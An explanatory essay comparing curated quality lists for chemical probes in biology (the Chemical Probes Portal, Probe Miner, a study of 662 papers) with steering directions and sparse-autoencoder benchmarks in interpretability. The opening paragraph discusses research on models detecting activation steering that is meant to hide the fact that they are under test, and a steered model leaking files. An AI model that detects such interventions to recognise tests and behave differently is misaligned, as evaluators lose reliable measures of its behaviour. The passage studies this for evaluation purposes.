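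Research on concept injection raises a complication that biologists don't face, which is that a model may detect the intervention. Lederman and Mahowald note that a model able to detect interference with its activations would have one more clue about its situation. Steering meant to suppress a model's recognition that it is in a test could then reveal the test. For now, most models miss most injections and mainly report them when told to look. But Singh and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa, who trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to detect steering 95.5% of the time with no false alarms. An evaluator can check for this by steering the model at the strength used in the test, asking it whether anything seems unusual, and comparing its answers with those it gives under an unrelated direction of the same strength.

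An unselective direction can still be useful to a developer searching for failures. If the steered model leaks files, the transcript shows one way it can fail, and the developer can investigate whether anything in ordinary use produces the same behaviour. Quoting the 12% as the model's leak rate with real users is a much stronger claim, and it is justified only if the direction changed the model's awareness of the test and very little else.

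## Curated lists of tools, and whether researchers follow them

Few biologists can test a compound on hundreds of proteins before using it, so chemists have built free public lists that recommend compounds, doses and controls for each protein. The lists have grown quickly, but the best evidence suggests that most biologists don't follow all of the advice.

### Expert ratings and statistical rankings

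The Chemical Probes Portal opened in 2015. Anyone can suggest a compound, and the staff ask three members of a panel of about 250 scientists to review it. According to *The Chemical Probes Portal*, the reviewers assess potency, selectivity, whether the compound reaches its target in cells, and how it works. They give the compound one to four stars for use in cells and, if the data allow, a separate rating for use in animals. Three or four stars count as a recommendation. The reviewers also comment on the recommended concentration in cells, suitable controls and known problems.

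The Chemical Probes Portal also lists compounds that biologists should not use to study a single protein. It calls them "unsuitables" (formerly "historical compounds"). According to its *Unsuitables* page, many were once valuable, often as the first compound for their target, and some researchers deliberately choose a compound that hits many proteins. Each entry has a warning image and a note about what is wrong with the compound, but no stars. The page gives staurosporine as an example.

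In 2022 the Chemical Probes Portal had 547 probes for 425 targets, and 248 historical compounds. By November 2024 it had 803 probes for 570 targets, and 258 compounds listed as unsuitable. The Institute of Cancer Research's *A decade of supporting robust scientific discovery*, written for the Portal's tenth anniversary in 2025, gives a total of nearly 1,200 compounds, which probably includes the unsuitable ones. In late November 2026 the Portal's home page, *Increasing the quality and robustness of biological and biomedical research*, showed 686 targets and 1,914 reviews. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, so most human proteins still have no entry.

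Probe Miner, which opened in 2018, ranks compounds by calculation. According to Licciardello and Workman, it draws on published measurements of more than 1.8 million compounds and 2,200 human proteins, and scores the compounds on six measures based on the usual criteria for chemical probes. It covers many proteins that no expert has reviewed, and popularity doesn't affect a compound's score. But public data can be patchy or inconsistent, and the highest-ranked compound for a neglected protein may still be a poor one.

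The two approaches sometimes disagree. In 2022, Sterling and colleagues looked up eight probes on both the Portal and Probe Miner. All eight had three or four stars on the Portal. Probe Miner ranked six of them in the top 12% of compounds for their targets, but it ranked UNC1999 195th of 211 for EZH2 and THZ1 171st of 374 for CDK7. THZ1 ranked low because it also acts on two related kinases, CDK12 and CDK13.

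GSK-J4 shows how a ranking can mislead someone who reads only the top line. The compound ranked first of 52 is GSK-J1, the form that GSK-J4 turns into inside cells. The Portal lists GSK-J1 as a compound to avoid because it can't enter cells by itself. A biologist who added GSK-J1 to cells might see no effect and wrongly conclude that the target didn't matter. Licciardello and Workman recommend using both resources, and suggest the Portal for non-experts.

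### Donated probes and Target 2035

Drug companies have good chemical probes that they never publish. In 2017 the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) and seven companies started a programme to give some of them away. Melliou reports in *SGC's Donated Chemical Probes Program* that by 2023 the programme had 107 probes, 94 of them from industry, for 117 targets. Two expert committees assess each candidate. At a meeting in May 2023, they considered 12 candidates, approved six and gave five more conditional approval.

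SGC's *Donated chemical probes* listed nearly 130 probes in early 2026, and all but four came with an inactive control. On the Portal, only 332 of the 803 probes had one in 2024. The donated set includes BAY-3827 and gives its targets as AMPK and RSK1, so a biologist ordering it can immediately see its main weakness. The set also includes a probe for MTH1.

These efforts are part of Target 2035, which Arrowsmith and Workman describe as an attempt to find, by 2035, compounds that together act on most human proteins. One of its newer projects is LIGAND-AI, led by the SGC and the drug company Pfizer. ChEMBL's *Supporting LIGAND-AI's search for ligands for understudied targets* describes a five-year plan for 18 partners to look for molecules that bind to thousands of little-studied proteins. Those molecules will only be starting points for chemical probes.

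### What 662 papers did

Sterling and colleagues studied how biologists use good probes. They screened 1,131 articles on the eight probes and kept 662 research papers in which researchers had used one of the probes in cells. For each paper, they checked whether the researchers had stayed within the recommended concentration and, where available, used the inactive control and another inhibitor of the same target.

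| Probe and target | Papers | Always above the recommended concentration | Used the inactive control | Used a second inhibitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC1999 (EZH2) | 49 | 35% | 12% | 47% |
| UNC0638 (G9a and GLP) | 54 | 70% | 2% | 43% |
| GSK-J4 (KDM6) | 153 | 12% | 11% | none available |
| A-485 (CBP and p300) | 30 | 47% | 10% | 40% |
| AMG900 (Aurora kinases) | 21 | 14% | none available | 48% |
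| AZD1152 (Aurora kinases) | 128 | 31% | none available | 39% |
| AZD2014 (mTOR) | 93 | 14% | none available | 60% |
| THZ1 (CDK7) | 134 | 2% | 7% | 31% |
| All | 662 | 22% | 8% | 42% |

The 2% for UNC0638's inactive control is one paper out of 54. Four of the probes had both an inactive control and an orthogonal probe, so papers on those four could meet all three requirements. Only 11 of those 267 papers (4%) did.

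Only 19 of the 267 papers used the inactive control, so the other 248 failed whatever else they did. Eleven of the 19 also met the other two requirements. The 4% figure makes the problem look slightly worse than it is, because a second probe is usually the better check and far more papers used one.

Sterling and colleagues propose a "rule of two", under which every study should use at least two compounds at the recommended concentrations, either two orthogonal probes or a probe with its inactive control. Where both kinds of check exist, they recommend using both. We can roughly estimate from the table how many papers would have met the looser version. Of the 267 papers on the four probes, 100 used a second inhibitor, 19 used the inactive control, and at least 11 used both, so at most 108 (40%) had two suitable compounds. The true share is probably lower, because this estimate ignores concentration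 and many of the second inhibitors were poor choices. Some were close chemical relatives of the first probe, and others were much less selective.

The concentration results depend on where the limit is set. For GSK-J4, 47% of papers stayed within the Portal's limit of 5 micromolar, but 81% stayed within 10 micromolar, a looser limit based on a figure on the SGC's website. Sterling and colleagues also counted generously, marking a paper as breaking the limit only if none of its experiments stayed within it. But they didn't judge whether researchers had a good reason for using a high dose.

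The review can't show how many biologists still use bad compounds, because it started from papers that used good ones. It also left out the basic check of whether each paper showed that the probe had bound its target in the cells under study. In the Institute of Cancer Research's *As research tools improve, our use of them must evolve too* (2023), Workman, who directs the Portal, reports hearing from Munoz, one of the review's authors, that few papers showed this either. (The post mistakenly gives 58% as the share of papers that used a second inhibitor. It is the share that didn't.) Workman also points out that a paper can miss a requirement and still reach the right conclusion.

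### Why good advice wasn't enough

Biologists had plenty of time to learn the rules, some of which were 10 to 15 years old by 2023. The extra work doesn't explain much of the failure to follow them either. Sterling and colleagues estimate that the added controls take a few more plates or wells of cells and one or two more lanes on a gel.

Part of the problem is that inactive controls are hard to get. Workman notes that most chemical probes have none and that suppliers sell few of those that exist. But biologists often skip controls they could get. Only 3 of the 30 papers on A-485 used its control, A-486, which the SGC gives away, though some of those papers may have been published before the SGC began offering it.

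Habit probably matters more, because researchers copy methods from published papers, including any missing controls. By January 2023 the 662 papers had been cited 14,896 times. Among papers on probes that have an inactive control, 83% of the citations went to papers that had not used it. Papers that had used it were cited more often, about 46 times each compared with 20, but there were only 35 of them, so a few heavily cited papers could explain the difference.

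All 11 papers that met every requirement had a chemical biologist among their authors. This suggests that expertise helps, although the evidence would be stronger if we knew how many of the other 256 papers had one too. The Chemical Probes Portal has tried to spread that expertise by running "hackathons" since 2023, where students review compounds alongside experts. It scheduled the eleventh for July 2026.

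Journals may have more influence than curated lists. Sterling and colleagues observe that many cancer journals now expect experiments to use more than one RNA interference molecule and at least two cell lines, so researchers do run extra checks when they can't publish without them. The group wants reviewers to expect similar checks for chemical probes, and provides a five-item checklist.

Nobody seems to have repeated the count since 2023. The Portal's 2024 update says that poor practice continues, but it cites the same review. The 2026 papers that still used compound C and LY294002 also suggest that poor practice continues, but a few examples can't show whether the overall rate has changed.

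### The nearest counterparts in interpretability

Interpretability researchers have catalogues and benchmarks, but no equivalent of the Portal. Neuronpedia is the largest catalogue, with 50 million searchable features and other directions. The page for a feature shows the texts that activate it most, the tokens it promotes and how often it is active. Visitors can test the feature on their own text, or use it to steer a model and choose the strength.

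That is most of what a researcher needs to start checking a label. But a listing on Neuronpedia isn't a recommendation, and the site has no equivalent of the Portal's star ratings, recommended concentrations or list of unsuitable compounds. A researcher can find a feature labelled "deception" in seconds and still not know whether anyone has compared it with neighbouring features.

AxBench compares steering methods by having a language model grade the steered text. A good score shows that a method can put a concept into text without ruining the text, so the score mostly measures efficacy. An unselective direction could score well, because the grader doesn't check which related concepts also changed.

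SAEBench scores whole SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) calls it the standard set of tests and examines six of them. Two of the six train linear probes to see whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept, such as the language of a text. A third scores feature labels, and a fourth, RAVEL, tests whether researchers can change one fact without changing others.

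The remaining two are close to a chemist's selectivity test. In Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), researchers train a linear probe for each of several classes, such as professions. They then switch off the features that matter most to one linear probe and check whether its accuracy falls more than that of the others. In Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), they train a linear probe on biased examples, such as a set where every doctor is male, then switch off the features tied to gender and measure how much of the bias disappears.

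### Auditing the benchmark

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. Any difference between the scores had to be noise. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs tested once each need to differ by about

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78\,\sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is convincing at the usual 95% level.

| Test | Average score | Smallest convincing difference |
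|---|---|---|
| Linear probes on one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Linear probes on one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Feature labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, changing the chosen fact | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 features switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 features, an SAE would have to score nearly twice the average before one run could show that it was better.

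Chanin next trained four very different SAEs and tested them at 28 points during training. With 500 features switched off, both TPP and SCR scores fell over training, when they should have risen as the SAEs improved. Chanin also tested SCR on artificial data with known directions. When he switched off many features, SCR tended to give higher scores to SAEs that matched those directions less well. Chanin concludes that researchers shouldn't use either test to evaluate SAEs.

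The other tests could separate very different SAEs but were less reliable on similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of one design, three times each, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, which is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. If a researcher had trained each variant once and picked the one with the best score, the choice would have depended mostly on the random seed.

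The most reliable test trains linear probes on 113 datasets. Much of its reliability comes from its size, so larger test sets might make some of the other tests reliable too. But this test only reads activations. The only two tests that failed were the ones that came closest to measuring whether an intervention is selective, so a good SAEBench score is currently little help to someone who wants to steer a model.

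### A record for one steering direction

A record for a single direction could look like a page on the Portal. It would identify the exact model and layer, because the direction is a list of numbers that is meaningless in another model. It would also list the prompts used to find the direction, the range of useful strengths, the rival concepts that researchers have tested, the control results and any known failures.

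Xu and Sun reported enough about their Kantian vector for Llama-3.1-8B to fill in most of one:

| Entry | Kantian vector |
|---|---|
| Model and layer | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 20 of 32 |
| Source | Average difference between Kantian and neutral prompts on 64 moral dilemmas, at the last token |
| Strengths tested | Main tests below the vector's natural length, with follow-ups at that length and twice that length |
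| Nearest neighbour tested | A utilitarian vector made the same way |
| Selectivity against that neighbour | Average specificity of 0.02 in the main tests and 0.06 at twice the natural length |
| Positive controls | Written instructions reached 0.81, and vectors for tone reached 0.28 |
| Second tool | A vector from a linear probe, but too similar to count as independent |
| Scoring | A language model, with no human check |
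| Known failures | No useful rise in the Kantian score in the main tests; clear effects mostly moved both frameworks' scores the same way |
| Better label | "Apply some stated perspective" |

This vector would belong with the unsuitables on the Portal. The most important entry missing from its record is a recommended strength, which Xu and Sun can't supply because they found no strength at which the vector clearly favoured Kantian reasoning. Someone who found only the vector and its name would learn none of this, but could read the whole record in a minute.

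The record should also come with files for the utilitarian vector and a few matched random directions. Sharing these files takes almost no effort, whereas the SGC has to make and mail its inactive controls. Few biologists used the controls available to them, so it would be safer still if steering software ran the controls automatically.

### Records that expire

One laboratory's warning about staurosporine is useful to every other laboratory for decades, because the molecule hasn't changed since 1986 and human cells still contain the same kinases. A feature, by contrast, belongs to one SAE trained on one layer of one model. Neuronpedia lists 40 models, 18 of them versions of Google's Gemma, and has separate collections of SAEs for Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. A record for a Gemma 2 feature doesn't apply to Gemma 3, and the same feature may not appear in a second SAE for Gemma 2.

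There are also far too many features for experts to review. The Portal has collected 1,914 reviews in eleven years, and Neuronpedia has 50 million entries. Automatic scores like Probe Miner's are more realistic for the whole catalogue, and people could review only the few directions that support important claims. Chanin's audit suggests that automatic tests of selectivity aren't ready for this yet, although checks on a single feature, such as Arad and colleagues' output score, take little enough compute to run on a very large number of features.

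A record becomes less useful as attention moves to newer models, though their release doesn't make it false. Anyone can still download Gemma-2-2B, and researchers still use it. But if a company withdraws a model that only it could run, nobody can check the record for that model again.

The prompts and tests remain useful for longer than the vectors. Xu and Sun's 64 dilemmas, two sets of instructions and scoring rules will work on any model that can answer a question, so a researcher can rebuild both vectors for the next release and repeat the comparison. Their vectors failed in the main tests on all three models, so anyone using the same method on a fourth has good reason to expect the same problem.
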